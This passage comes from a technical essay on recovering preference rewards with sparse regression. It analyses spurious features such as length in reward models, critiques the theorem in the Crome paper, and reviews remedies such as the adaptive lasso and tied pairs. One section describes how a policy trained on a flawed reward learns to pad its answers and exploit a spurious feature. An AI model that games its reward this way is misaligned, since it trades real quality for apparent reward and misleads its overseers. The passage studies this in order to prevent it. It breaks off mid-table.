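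The lasso is not the most likely source of this estimate. Zou points out that with only two features, one of them relevant, the irrepresentable sum is their correlation, so the condition always holds. Without noise and with τ = 0.05, the lasso gives (0.95, 0). But the sum here is 0.98, close to the limit of 1. With noise and the recommended penalty for 2,048 features, the lasso would include length in about 35% of datasets, regardless of the number of pairs. A larger penalty would reduce this share but shrink the accuracy coefficient more (own calculation).

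Ridge regression is a more likely source, because it spreads weight over correlated features. In the noiseless example, a ridge penalty of 0.1‖θ‖² added to half the mean squared error gives θ = (0.50, 0.41) (own calculation).

### Why training a policy changes the correlation

A language model trained against this estimate would pad its answers, as in the earlier example, and so break the correlation. The amount of padding depends on the penalty for each change. Suppose raising accuracy by a carries a penalty of a²/2 in reward units, while raising length by b carries a penalty of only b²/20. Under the true reward, the best choice is to raise accuracy by 1 and leave length alone. Under the estimate (0.5, 0.5), the best choice is to raise accuracy by 0.5 and length by 5. This raises the estimated reward by 2.75 and the true reward by 0.5 (own calculation). Most of the apparent improvement comes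 from added length without a matching gain in accuracy, a combination the original data almost never contained.

Developers usually penalise departures from the original model, and this can preserve the correlation. If the original answers' features follow a normal distribution, the best policy under the standard penalty, Kullback–Leibler divergence, shifts their averages in the direction Σθ̂ and leaves their covariance Σ unchanged. For the estimate (0.5, 0.5), this direction is (0.99, 0.99), compared with (1, 0.98) for the true reward. With equal penalties, using the estimate instead of the true reward reduces the gain in accuracy by only 1% (own calculation). This result assumes that long, inaccurate answers are extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.98. If the original model produces them more often, or the penalty is weak, training can make the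 model produce more of them.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built tasks in which a policy breaks a correlation in this way. In one, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A reward for calm water would fit these recordings, but the agent can earn it by stopping anywhere. The environment is the same in training and testing, so only the change in policy breaks the correlation.

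When the task included a strip of lava to avoid, standard preference learning averaged a true return of 8.7 over five runs, with a spread of 12.8. The paper attributes such spreads to how often the learned reward favours the spurious goal. Its own method, which also selects the most informative recordings to compare, averaged 17.7 with a spread of 2.0. Five runs is a small sample, and the paper calls its statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The reward models were neural networks, so the experiment shows the danger of correlated features, but not a failure of the lasso in particular.

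### Removing small coefficients

The simplest remedy is to discard small lasso coefficients. In the example with five causal features and ρ = 0.4, this can't work with 1,000 pairs, because the length coefficient is about as large as the causal ones. With 100,000 pairs, the causal coefficients are 0.96 and the length coefficient is 0.06, so almost any cut-off between them gives the correct support. As long as the coefficient estimates converge, more pairs therefore help the lasso with a cut-off, though not the lasso alone.

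Zou's adaptive lasso automates this idea. The analyst first computes some estimate θ̃, for example by ordinary least squares, and then solves

minimise ‖y − Zθ‖² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|/|θ̃ⱼ|^γ

where γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. A feature with a small first estimate gets a heavy penalty, and a feature with a large one gets a light penalty. As pairs accumulate, the first estimates of irrelevant features approach zero and their penalties grow without limit, while those of causal features settle at fixed values. Zou proves that, with a suitable λ, the adaptive lasso finds the right support with probability approaching 1 and estimates the causal coefficients as accurately as if the analyst had known the support in advance.

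In the example with ρ = 0.4 and γ = 1, the adaptive version of the irrepresentable condition holds as long as the initial estimate for length is below 0.5 in absolute value and the initial estimates for the causal features are close to 1. With only these six features, the least-squares estimate for length exceeds this limit in about 11% of datasets with 50 pairs and practically never with 1,000 pairs (own calculation). *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) recommends the adaptive lasso because it selects variables more reliably when the irrepresentable condition fails.

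The adaptive lasso depends on its first estimate, and one that favours the spurious features will make the selection worse. Least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer pairs than features. A lasso can supply the first estimate instead, but any feature it drops gets an infinite penalty and can't return.

Non-convex penalties reduce the shrinkage that lets the spurious feature in. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD), by Jianqing Fan and Runze Li, acts like the lasso near zero but flattens out for large coefficients, so it stops shrinking them. Once the causal coefficients are no longer shrunk, they leave nothing in the residuals for length to explain. Bridge penalties, which sum |θⱼ|^q with q below 1, flatten out more gradually. However, an algorithm that minimises a non-convex penalty can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

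The four-pair example separates these methods. The table gives the exact fit that each rule chooses (own calculation).

| Rule | Accuracy and completeness, each | Three spurious features, each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest non-zero coefficients | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest ℓ1 norm | 0 | 0.56 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Adaptive lasso, starting from the smallest sum of squares | 0 | 0.56 |
| Smallest sum of square roots (bridge, q = 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

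The adaptive lasso fails because its first estimate gives the spurious features slightly more weight. The bridge penalty succeeds because it is lower for the truth (2) than for the spurious fit (2.24). But the spurious fit is a local minimum, so an algorithm that starts from the basis pursuit solution and takes small steps will stay there.

### Keeping or transforming correlated features

According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), the lasso tends to select one variable from a highly correlated group and may omit others that are relevant. The elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the ℓ1 penalty, tends to keep the whole group. Keeping the group is useful if several of its features are causal, or if the analyst wants a shortlist that doesn't change with every new sample.

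The elastic net is a poor way to separate a causal feature from a spurious one. In the example with a correlation of 0.98, adding the earlier ridge penalty to the lasso changes the estimate from (0.95, 0) to (0.48, 0.39), so length gets a nonzero weight again. On the four pairs, an elastic net that fits the data exactly selects either the three spurious features or all five features, depending on the weight of the squared penalty (own calculation).

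Another approach is to transform the design matrix so that its columns are uncorrelated. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) orders the features and replaces each column with the part that earlier columns don't explain, scaled to length 1. The irrepresentable condition then holds if the original columns are linearly independent and each relevant feature comes before the irrelevant features correlated with it.

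The order is therefore crucial. Suppose only accuracy matters, and its correlation with length is 0.6. Length gets a coefficient of 0.6 if it comes first, but zero if accuracy comes first, because length then keeps only the part unrelated to accuracy (own calculation). The analyst has to choose the order from the data, which is almost as hard as selecting the features. Requiring linear independence also rules out datasets with fewer pairs than features.

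Preconditioned lasso methods keep the features unchanged and replace the penalty ‖θ‖₁ with ‖Sᵀθ‖₁ for some matrix S. Kelner, Koehler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lasso with Latents* that earlier work found good choices of S for some dependence structures among the features, but the analyst had to know the structure.

Kelner and colleagues study correlations that come from a few unobserved variables. In preference data, one such variable might be the effort a writer put into an answer, which could make it longer, tidier and more accurate. Their method scales every feature to variance 1, then checks how well a linear combination of the other features, with coefficients of limited ℓ1 norm, predicts each feature. If a combination predicts a feature almost perfectly, the method halves that feature's squared scale factor, which lowers its penalty, and checks again. Finally, it runs the lasso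 with the new penalties. With h unobserved variables, this needs on the order of (s² + h) log d observations, whereas the lasso with ordinary scaling can need a number proportional to d.

The guarantee covers only prediction error, and lowering the penalty on predictable features can make support recovery harder. In the example with ρ = 0.4, the five causal features explain 80% of the variance in length, so length is the most predictable of the six. If each penalty is set in proportion to the standard deviation that the other features leave unexplained, the penalty on length falls more than those on the causal features, and the irrepresentable sum rises from 2 to 3.3 times its limit (own calculation). Kelner and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use exactly these penalties, but the example shows why the support needs its own test even when prediction is good.

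### Searching over subsets

In the basic example, replacing a causal feature with length raises the mean squared error by 0.56. With 100 pairs and a noise standard deviation of 1, best-subset search would choose the wrong five features in fewer than one dataset in a thousand (own calculation). The lasso fails on the same problem however many pairs are used.

The obstacle is computational and may be unavoidable for difficult design matrices. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) compares best subset with a lasso that keeps only its s largest coefficients. Best subset achieves the fast rate for any design matrix. The bound for the lasso is larger by a factor of 1/κ², where κ is the restricted eigenvalue constant, so it is 100 times as large when κ = 0.1.

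They then construct matrices on which every polynomial-time method that returns at most s features incurs nearly the same factor, assuming a widely believed hypothesis in complexity theory. The theorem does not cover methods that return more features. For those, Kelner and colleagues give evidence, based on a different conjecture, that efficient algorithms sometimes need about s² log d observations where best subset needs s log d.

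Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025), in *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, prove that an efficient algorithm can predict well for almost any design matrix if the relevant features are a random subset of all features. The number of observations it needs grows with s⁴ log d, so only logarithmically in d. A problem can therefore be hard only if its particular set of relevant features is unfavourable for its design matrix.

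Preference data may well contain such a match. If length correlates with accuracy, completeness and clear reasoning because writers use extra words to achieve them, the features people value are far from a random subset. The theorem also bounds only prediction error, so it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the causal features.

Best-subset selection is computationally feasible for a short list of readable features. Choosing five of the 32 features that Movva and colleagues learn from a preference dataset means comparing 201,376 subsets, which an ordinary computer can do, whereas choosing five of 2,048 hidden features from a language model means comparing about 3 × 10¹⁴. Zou also warns that best-subset selection is highly variable, because a small change in the data can change which subset wins. An analyst who uses it should repeat the search on resampled pairs and report every subset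 that wins regularly.

Even exhaustive search needs pairs in which length and the causal features don't vary together. With five causal features and ρ = 0.44, just below the maximum, length alone predicts the reward differences with a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with a variance of 5. An analyst who doesn't know s must decide whether removing that error justifies four more features. With 50 pairs and a noise standard deviation of 1, the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule that adds a penalty of log n for each extra feature, would on average rank length alone above the five causal features. With 1,000 pairs, it would rank the causal features higher (own calculation). If the correlation reached its maximum, length would predict the reward perfectly on these data, and the analyst could detect the error only by using pairs in which the correlation doesn't hold.

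## Pairs that change one attribute at a time

If length and accuracy rise and fall together in natural pairs, an analyst can separate them by rewriting an answer so that only its accuracy changes. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair, and any reward difference between them must come from accuracy. The Crome method builds much of its training data this way, using a language model to do the rewriting. Srivastava and colleagues also offered a theorem that, for such pairs, basis pursuit recovers the true reward almost regardless of the number of spurious attributes.

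### Two versions of the paper

The theorem appears in the paper's June 2025 version. The version that Srivastava and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 omits the theorem and its proof, without an explanation or a corrected statement, and leaves formal guarantees to future research. It still includes one consequence of the theorem, that the error grows at most linearly with the number of causal attributes, as a remark.

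The published abstract is also worded more cautiously. Srivastava and colleagues now describe the method as "inspired by" a causal model, and the causal attributes as those a language model "deems" relevant. The June 2025 theorem is therefore the only one to examine.

### The premises and the claim

The theorem has six premises. The paper writes k and ℓ for the numbers p and q below.

- There are p causal attributes C₁, …, C_p and q spurious attributes S₁, …, S_q. Each is +1 if the answer has it and −1 if not.
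- The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two causal attributes, and most of the weights are zero. A product such as C₁C₂ allows accuracy to matter more in a complete answer than in an incomplete one.
- The learner fits a coefficient to every attribute, causal or spurious, and to every product of two attributes.
- Changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.
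- Each pair consists of a random answer from the original data and an ideal rewrite, which reverses one randomly chosen causal attribute and leaves all the others alone.
- The learner observes the exact reward difference for each of m pairs and applies basis pursuit.

Let θ_rest contain the true coefficients except for the largest ones, of which the theorem sets aside fewer than p/80. The claim is that, with high probability,

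‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ c‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/p + √(8 log(p + q)/m))

for some constant c. If the true reward has fewer than p/80 non-zero coefficients, θ_rest is zero and recovery is exact.

The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. With 100 causal attributes, increasing the spurious attributes from 100 to 10,000 would require only 74% more pairs to keep the second term the same size (own calculation).

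### What the rewrites remove

The rewrites leave every spurious attribute unchanged, so the difference in each S is zero, and so is the difference in each product of two S's. These columns of the design matrix vanish. With p = 5 and q = 100, the learner starts with 5,565 columns, and 515 remain after the rewrites:

| Type of column | Natural pairs | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attributes | 5 | 5 |
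| Spurious attributes | 100 | 0 |
| Products of two causal attributes | 10 | 10 |
| Products of two spurious attributes | 4,950 | 0 |
| Products of a causal and a spurious attribute | 500 | 500 |

The columns for the causal attributes also become orthogonal. Each pair changes only one causal attribute, so no two of these columns are non-zero in the same row. These columns are exactly orthogonal in every sample, even if accuracy and completeness are strongly correlated in the original answers.

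However, a column of zeros contains no evidence about the effect of length. Basis pursuit gives length a coefficient of zero because any other value would raise the ℓ1 norm without improving the fit, and it would do so even if people cared a great deal about length. Counterfactual pairs thus allow the learner to measure the effect of accuracy without interference from length, but they can't test the assumption that length has no direct effect.

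Original pairs can test it, and the two kinds of data work well together. Take the earlier example with five uncorrelated causal features, each with a correlation of 0.4 with length, where the irrepresentable sum was 2, twice the limit. Suppose the causal features are ±1 equally often, the two answers in an original pair are independent, and the analyst adds r counterfactual pairs for every original one. With columns scaled to equal length, the sum becomes

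4 / √(4 + 1.6r)

which is below 1 once r exceeds 7.5 (own calculation). Srivastava and colleagues generate about ten causal rewrites for each original pair, which would be enough in this example. But after filtering, their whole training set is only about 3.5 times the size of the original data. Even if every added pair were a causal rewrite, r would be 2.5 and the sum 1.4.

### Where the incoherence step fails

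The proof requires the Gram matrix Σ of the counterfactual pairs to be close to the identity. According to the proof, every entry of Σ − I is at most 4/p plus a sampling error, because two columns are rarely non-zero in the same pair, which makes the average of their product small.

That is correct for the off-diagonal entries, but the same zeros also shrink the diagonal entries. A causal attribute changes in one pair in p, and its difference is then 2 or −2, so its diagonal entry, the mean squared difference, is 4/p. The diagonal entry for a product of two causal attributes is 8/p, because reversing either attribute changes the product. The claimed bound requires these entries to be near 1.

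The theorem covers at least one coefficient only if p is above 80. The diagonal entries for the causal attributes are then below 0.05, so they differ from 1 by more than 0.95, while the claimed limit on that difference is below 0.05 plus sampling error. Adding pairs doesn't close this gap, because it only reduces the sampling error, and the diagonal entries converge to 4/p (own calculation).

For small p, the inequality can hold, but the theorem then guarantees exact recovery only for a reward whose coefficients are all zero. Crome's experiments, for example, use five causal attributes per prompt, and with p = 5, p/80 is about 0.06. A reward with five non-zero coefficients would need more than 400 causal attributes.

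### The correlations that survive

Rescaling the columns so that each has a mean square of 1 corrects the diagonal, but it also enlarges the other entries by removing their factor of 1/p. In the table, each mean is an average over the answers before rewriting, and S′ is a second spurious attribute (own calculation).

| Pair of columns | Correlation after rescaling |
|---|---|
| C₁ and C₂ | 0 |
| C₁S and C₂S′ | 0 |
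| C₁ and C₁S | mean of S |
| C₁S and C₁S′ | mean of SS′ |
| C₁C₂ and C₁ | mean of C₂, divided by √2 |
| C₁C₂ and C₁S | mean of C₂S, divided by √2 |
| C₁C₂ and C₁C₃ | mean of C₂C₃, divided by 2 |

For example, when a rewrite reverses C₁ and leaves S unchanged, the change in C₁S is S times the change in C₁. The columns for C₁ and C₁S therefore agree when the answer has the spurious attribute and have opposite signs when it doesn't, so they mostly agree if most answers have it.

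As stated in the proof, a nonzero product of two columns reflects the correlations in the original data. These correlations looked harmless only because the proof averaged them with many zeros. If long answers tend to have headings, so that the mean of SS′ is 0.6, then accuracy × length and accuracy × headings have a correlation of 0.6 in the counterfactual pairs.

Suppose S is politeness and every answer in the dataset is polite, as answers from a well-trained chatbot might be. Then C₁S equals C₁ in every answer and every rewrite. The columns for accuracy and for accuracy × politeness are identical, so no method can distinguish them, and basis pursuit could select either because both fits have the same norm. A reward of C₁S ranks polite answers correctly, but it ranks inaccurate rude answers above accurate rude ones.

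Even mild imbalance violates the entrywise condition from the earlier section, which requires correlations of at most 1/(32s). For s = 1, the limit is 0.031, so any spurious attribute present in more than 51.6% of answers violates the condition (own calculation).

These averages run over the whole pool of answers, including answers to different prompts. If the reward is linear, a feature that the prompt fixes, such as the topic, has no effect on an ordinary comparison. It can have an effect when the reward includes products of features, because accuracy could matter more for medical questions than for poems.

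### When basis pursuit still works

The failure of the proof doesn't mean that basis pursuit fails. Suppose the true reward contains no products, and the learner fits only the attributes and the products of a causal and a spurious attribute. In the pairs that reverse accuracy, dividing the reward difference by the change in accuracy always gives the same number, the true coefficient θ₁. An exact fit with coefficient b₁ on accuracy and gⱼ on its product with Sⱼ must satisfy

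b₁ + Σ gⱼSⱼ = θ₁

in each of the answers that were rewritten. Since every Sⱼ is ±1, the left side can't exceed the sum of the absolute coefficients, so no exact fit has a smaller ℓ1 norm than the true one. Another fit can match this norm only by using spurious attributes that are constant across all these answers.

Basis pursuit therefore finds the true reward, however strongly the spurious attributes correlate with each other or with the causal ones, as long as none of them is constant. With p = 5 and q = 100, about 85 pairs are enough with 99% probability if each spurious attribute is present in half the answers, and about 1,050 if each is present in 95% (own calculation). The number of pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of q, so the theorem's main claim holds in this special case.

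This changes when the learner also fits products of causal attributes, as in the theorem. Suppose an analyst starts only with answers that are both accurate and complete, and rewrites each one to make one of these two attributes worse. The true reward is C₁ + C₂. The table compares it with a reward consisting only of the product C₁C₂.

| Answer | True reward, C₁ + C₂ | Estimated reward, C₁C₂ |
|---|---|---|
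| Accurate and complete | 2 | 1 |
| Inaccurate and complete | 0 | −1 |
| Accurate and incomplete | 0 | −1 |
| Inaccurate and incomplete | −2 | 1 |

The true reward and the product both fall by 2 in every rewrite, so both fit the data exactly. Basis pursuit selects the product because its ℓ1 norm is 1, while the true reward's is 2. The estimated reward gives an answer that is both inaccurate and incomplete the same score as a good one. Rescaling the columns doesn't change which reward is selected (own calculation).

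Rewriting an answer that is both inaccurate and incomplete would rule this out. Crome improves rejected answers as well as degrading chosen ones, so its rewrites start from a wider range of answers. But a rejected answer in a preference dataset is often nearly as good as the chosen one, so answers that are poor on several attributes at once may still be rare.

### From the Gram matrix to the error

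Even if the claimed incoherence held, the last step of the proof would give a weaker bound than the theorem. Write ε for the largest entry of Σ − I in absolute value, h for the error, and t for the number of large coefficients set aside. With a sign corrected, the proof arrives at

‖h‖² ≤ 8tε‖h‖² + 8ε‖θ_rest‖₁²

If t is below p/80 and ε is at most 5/p, the first term on the right is at most half of the left side. This leaves ‖h‖² ≤ 16ε‖θ_rest‖₁², and taking square roots gives

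‖h‖ ≤ 4√ε · ‖θ_rest‖₁

The printed theorem has ε where this calculation gives √ε. With 100 causal attributes and unlimited pairs, ε is 0.04 and √ε is 0.2 (own calculation).

The correction also affects a remark still in the published version. If nearly all products of causal attributes matter and each has a coefficient of about 1, ‖θ_rest‖₁ grows like p². Multiplying this by 1/p gives an error that grows like p, which is the rate in the remark, but multiplying by 1/√p gives an error that grows like p^1.5 (own calculation).

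The sampling error term also differs between the theorem, which has √(8 log(p + q)/m), and the proof, which has 8 log(p + q)/√m. With 100 causal and 1,000 spurious attributes, reducing this term to 1/p takes 560,000 pairs by the first formula and 31 million by the second (own calculation). Standard concentration inequalities support the first form, but with a larger constant.

### What a repaired theorem would assume

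For pairs that reverse attribute i, the learner in effect regresses the size of that attribute's effect on the other attributes of the answer. Adding up over all p attributes gives

hᵀΣh = (4/p) Σᵢ average of (hᵢ + Σₖ hᵢₖCₖ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼSⱼ)²

where k runs over the other causal attributes and j over the spurious ones. Collect the constant 1 and all the attributes of an answer in one vector, and suppose that the average of this vector times its own transpose has no eigenvalue below some κ > 0. Then hᵀΣh is at least (4κ/p)‖h‖² for a large sample, and the lasso arguments from the earlier section apply. They need about p times as many pairs as a design that changes every attribute in every pair, because here each attribute changes in only one pair in p (own calculation).

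A weaker assumption, limited to nearly sparse errors, would allow fewer pairs than columns. Under either assumption, no spurious attribute can be present in almost all of the answers that the analyst chooses to rewrite, and no two such attributes can nearly always occur together. The rewrites were supposed to make such conditions on the original data unnecessary.

An analyst can partly satisfy this condition by choosing the starting answers well. If nearly all the answers are polite, including more rude ones among those rewritten separates the effect of accuracy from that of accuracy × politeness. But the analyst has to know that politeness is a candidate attribute, whereas Crome's main attraction is that it doesn't require a list of spurious attributes.

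### Reward differences that nobody observes

The theorem assumes exact reward differences, which Crome does not have. No annotator compares its causal rewrites. Instead, Srivastava and colleagues label a rewrite as better than the original if the instruction was to improve the answer, and as worse if the instruction was to damage it. A language model checks only whether the rewrite made the intended change.

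Such labels contain no information about how much each attribute matters. Suppose the learner runs ℓ1-penalised logistic regression on the p causal attributes, the analyst rewrites each of them equally often, and the labels always favour the better version. The problem is then identical for every attribute, so all the estimated coefficients are equal. With p = 5 and a penalty of 0.05, each estimate is 0.97, whether the true coefficient is 3 or 0.3 (own calculation). In Crome, the relative weights have to come from the original preference pairs, where the spurious correlations are still present.

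The labels also can't show that an attribute was listed by mistake. If people don't care about formatting, the exact reward differences for formatting rewrites would be zero, and so would the estimated coefficient. But labels that always mark the "improved" formatting as preferred give formatting the same coefficient as accuracy.

Human judgements of the rewritten pairs would solve both problems. Under Bradley–Terry with σ = 1, people choose the version with attribute i with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2θᵢ)), so if they choose it 73% of the time, θᵢ = 0.5. Estimating such a coefficient with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 130 judgements, or about 640 for five attributes (own calculation). This assumes that each rewrite changes only the intended attribute and that the reward contains no products of attributes, but it requires neither sparsity nor an ℓ1 penalty.

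### Who decides which attributes are causal

In the theorem, the same p attributes apply to every answer, and the person who designs the rewrites knows them. Crome instead asks a language model to list five attributes for each prompt and to make them independent of one another. For a prompt in the paper that requests a table of two causes of global warming, the model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

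Format belongs on that list because the user asked for a table, but elsewhere the paper treats formatting as spurious. An attribute can evidently be causal for one prompt and spurious for another, and a single coefficient for all prompts can't represent that. Conciseness is also close to length with the sign reversed, and length is the paper's standard example of a spurious attribute.

The list of attributes also depends on which language model produces it. Srivastava and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B on 50 prompts. On average, the two models' lists shared 3.7 of the five attributes according to one judge model and 3.5 according to another. This agreement is reassuring, but two models trained on similar text could make the same mistake.

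If the list leaves out a causal attribute and the rewrites don't change it, its column is all zeros, like those of the spurious attributes, and basis pursuit sets its coefficient to zero. The design therefore assumes that any attribute nobody rewrites has no direct effect on the reward.

Srivastava and colleagues got clearly lower accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark with five fixed attributes that are commonly spurious, such as emoji, length and formatting, than with attributes from the language model.

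### Rewrites with side effects

The premise that causal attributes never affect spurious ones conflicts with another appendix of the same June 2025 paper, where Srivastava and colleagues explain that some spurious attributes change when a rewrite changes a causal one, and that separating the two is very hard. In both versions of the paper, they also call generating ideal counterfactual texts "intractable" and approximate them with a language model's rewrites.

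Small side effects can make an ℓ1 method recover the wrong reward. Suppose the reward depends equally on five causal attributes, and every improvement makes the answer three words longer while every deterioration makes it three words shorter. The length difference is then proportional to the reward difference in every pair, so length alone fits the data exactly. With columns scaled to equal Euclidean norm, this fit has less than half the ℓ1 norm of the true reward, so basis pursuit returns it. A one-word side effect would give the same result, because scaling removes the size of the change (own calculation).

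Real side effects are less regular. Let R be the correlation between the change in length and whether the rewrite raises or lowers the attribute, and suppose R is the same for every attribute. If people like all p attributes, the irrepresentable sum for length is R√p. With five attributes, a lasso fitted only to counterfactual pairs can't reliably exclude length once R exceeds 0.45 (own calculation).

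The style of the language model that does the rewriting is another possible side effect, since that model writes one answer in every pair. If all rewrites were improvements, a reward for its style would fit all the labels. Damaged versions have the same style but lose, so the association cancels if improved and damaged versions are equally common. With five attributes, the same limit of 0.45 allows up to about 72% of the pairs to be of one kind (own calculation). Crome's filter could disturb the balance, because it keeps only pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

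In the published version, Srivastava and colleagues checked whether improving an answer also made it longer or more sycophantic, meaning more flattering or more ready to agree with the user. Length differences cluster more tightly around zero in their rewritten pairs than in the original data, and improved answers aren't systematically longer. Improving an answer didn't make it more sycophantic either, according to scores from a language model.

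In the global warming example, damaging completeness empties the table's descriptions and makes the answer much shorter, while damaging conciseness makes it longer. These opposite effects can cancel in the average. If people like both attributes, cancelling in the average is enough for the irrepresentable sum, so the check on length is more relevant than it might appear. The check can't cover spurious attributes that nobody thought to measure. For those, Crome uses a second kind of synthetic pair, labelled as a tie, which the next section examines.

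### The RewardBench results

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and tested them on RewardBench, which contains pairs with a known better answer. They compared Crome with a plain reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs built from answers to other prompts. A pairwise model reads both answers together and predicts which is better, while a Bradley–Terry model gives each answer its own reward. The table shows the average accuracy they reported, in per cent.

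| Reward model | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

The Gemma-2-9B results are averages of three training runs. For the pairwise models, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.6 points, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gap. Most of the advantage over RRM came from safety questions (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). The advantage on ordinary chat was 0.4 points.

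These are neural networks trained without an ℓ1 constraint, on labels instead of reward differences, and with tied pairs in the data. The pairwise model doesn't compute a reward for each answer, so its output isn't necessarily a difference of two rewards. The results support Crome's way of building training data but provide no evidence for the theorem. Accuracy on RewardBench also doesn't measure whether a model found the right coefficients.

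RRM still scored only 82.6 with 50% more examples, so more data does not explain the gain. The reward model may simply have learned the judgements of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which chose the attributes and wrote the rewrites. When asked to judge the RewardBench pairs directly, Gemini scored 85.0, about three points less than the model trained on its rewrites. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that Crome does more than copy Gemini. But they gave Gemini no list of attributes for this test, and it might have judged better with one. A fairer comparison would have let it name the five attributes first and then judge the answers on each.

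Two further results suggest that the Crome model relies less on spurious features. Its pairwise version scored slightly lower than the plain model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (74.0 against 74.6) but did much better on RewardBench. A model that stops using a spurious feature should lose a little accuracy wherever that feature still correlates with preference.

The more direct test used 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the better answer is at least 20 tokens shorter. The plain model ranked 65% of them correctly, RRM 69% and Crome 83%. This comparison doesn't separate the contributions of causal rewrites and tied pairs, because both can reduce reliance on length. Causal rewrites can do so by showing changes in quality without matching changes in length, and tied pairs by giving answers of different lengths the same label.

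## Labels that reward spurious features, and tied pairs as a correction

Suppose annotators favour longer answers, perhaps because length looks like effort, even though only accuracy should count. Let θ be the true coefficients and b the bias that annotators add. The average reported reward difference for a pair is then

⟨θ, z⟩ + ⟨b, z⟩ = ⟨θ + b, z⟩

The data depend only on the sum θ + b. People who value length and people who mistake length for quality would give the same labels, so we cannot distinguish the two groups from those labels alone.

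### Label bias with uncorrelated features

Take the reported difference

y = Δaccuracy + 0.5 · Δlength

where the two feature differences are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The Gram matrix is close to the identity when there are many pairs, so incoherence, restricted eigenvalues and the irrepresentable condition all hold. With enough pairs, the lasso finds coefficients near 1 and 0.5 and selects both features. It has correctly recovered the reward behind the labels, and length belongs to that reward's support.

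If the only difficulty is that features are correlated, a better method or better pairs can show that length doesn't matter. But if the labels are biased towards length, a better method only estimates that bias more precisely.

An analyst can partly distinguish the two problems by asking annotators to judge pairs that differ only in length. If they show no preference, the length coefficient came from correlation or from the estimator. If they prefer the longer answer, they may value length or be making a mistake, and someone has to decide whether length ought to count.

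### When only a few labels are wrong

One way to avoid this decision is to assume that most labels are right. In 2024, Alexander Bukharin and colleagues gave every comparison its own error term δᵢ, so that the probability of the observed choice becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−⟨θ, uᵢ⟩ − δᵢ))

where uᵢ is again the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. They added an ℓ1 penalty on the error terms, which sets most of them to zero. If λ is the penalty per unit of error, a comparison gets a non-zero error term only when the model gives the observed choice a probability below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, for instance, the choice must have looked less than 20% likely (own calculation).

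Bukharin and colleagues proved that this method recovers the reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. This condition is reasonable when a handful of malicious annotators corrupt the labels, but even a low constant rate of misclicks would violate it, because the number of wrong labels would grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Other researchers changed the loss instead of adding error terms. Chowdhury and colleagues corrected it for random label flips, while Wu and colleagues trained for the worst case among datasets similar to the observed one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, point out that this work addresses random or adversarial errors and doesn't explain how models come to rely systematically on spurious features.

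The sparse-error approach fails when the length bias is systematic, because the bias then affects every pair whose answers differ in length. In the example, the error in each pair is 0.5 · Δlength. With 1,000 pairs and normally distributed differences, the absolute errors add up to about 400, while a single length coefficient of 0.5 fits the data equally well (own calculation). The coefficient is by far the sparser explanation, so the method leaves all the error terms at zero and rewards length.

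The bias is harder to see in binary choices. If annotators always chose the option with the higher biased reward, they would choose the less accurate answer in only about 15% of pairs (own calculation). But they would choose the longer answer in all of those pairs, so their mistakes would look like evidence of a reward for length.

### The equation a tied pair adds

A tied pair consists of two answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features. If they differ only in length, by one unit, the feature difference is (0, 1) and the label is 0. The pair therefore adds the equation

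0 · θ_accuracy + 1 · θ_length = 0

Biased labels contradict this equation, so a regression has to compromise.

Suppose the analyst adds r tied pairs for every ordinary pair, each with a length difference of +1 or −1. Least squares minimises

(1 − θ_accuracy)² + (0.5 − θ_length)² + r · θ_length²

which gives θ_accuracy = 1 and θ_length = 0.5/(1 + r). As many ties as ordinary pairs halve the length coefficient to 0.25, and four times as many reduce it to 0.1. Larger contrasts work better. If the tied answers differ by two units, one tie per ordinary pair already reduces the coefficient to 0.1 (own calculation).

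The analyst has to supply the labels, because the annotators in this example would report a difference of 0.5 for a one-unit gap in length, which would reinforce the bias.

For binary choices, the analyst can pick the winner of each tie at random. Predicting equal rewards then minimises the loss on the ties. With Bradley–Terry choices, normally distributed differences and as many ties as ordinary pairs, the length coefficient falls to about 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 from regression. Ties have more influence than in regression because the logistic loss curves most when the predicted rewards are nearly equal (own calculation).

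### Ties combined with the lasso

Ties shrink the length coefficient but never make it exactly zero, so an ℓ1 penalty seems a natural addition. The next table shows the result of adding a penalty of 0.1 per unit of coefficient to half the mean squared error over all pairs, including the ties (own calculation).

| Ties per ordinary pair | Accuracy coefficient | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
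| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |

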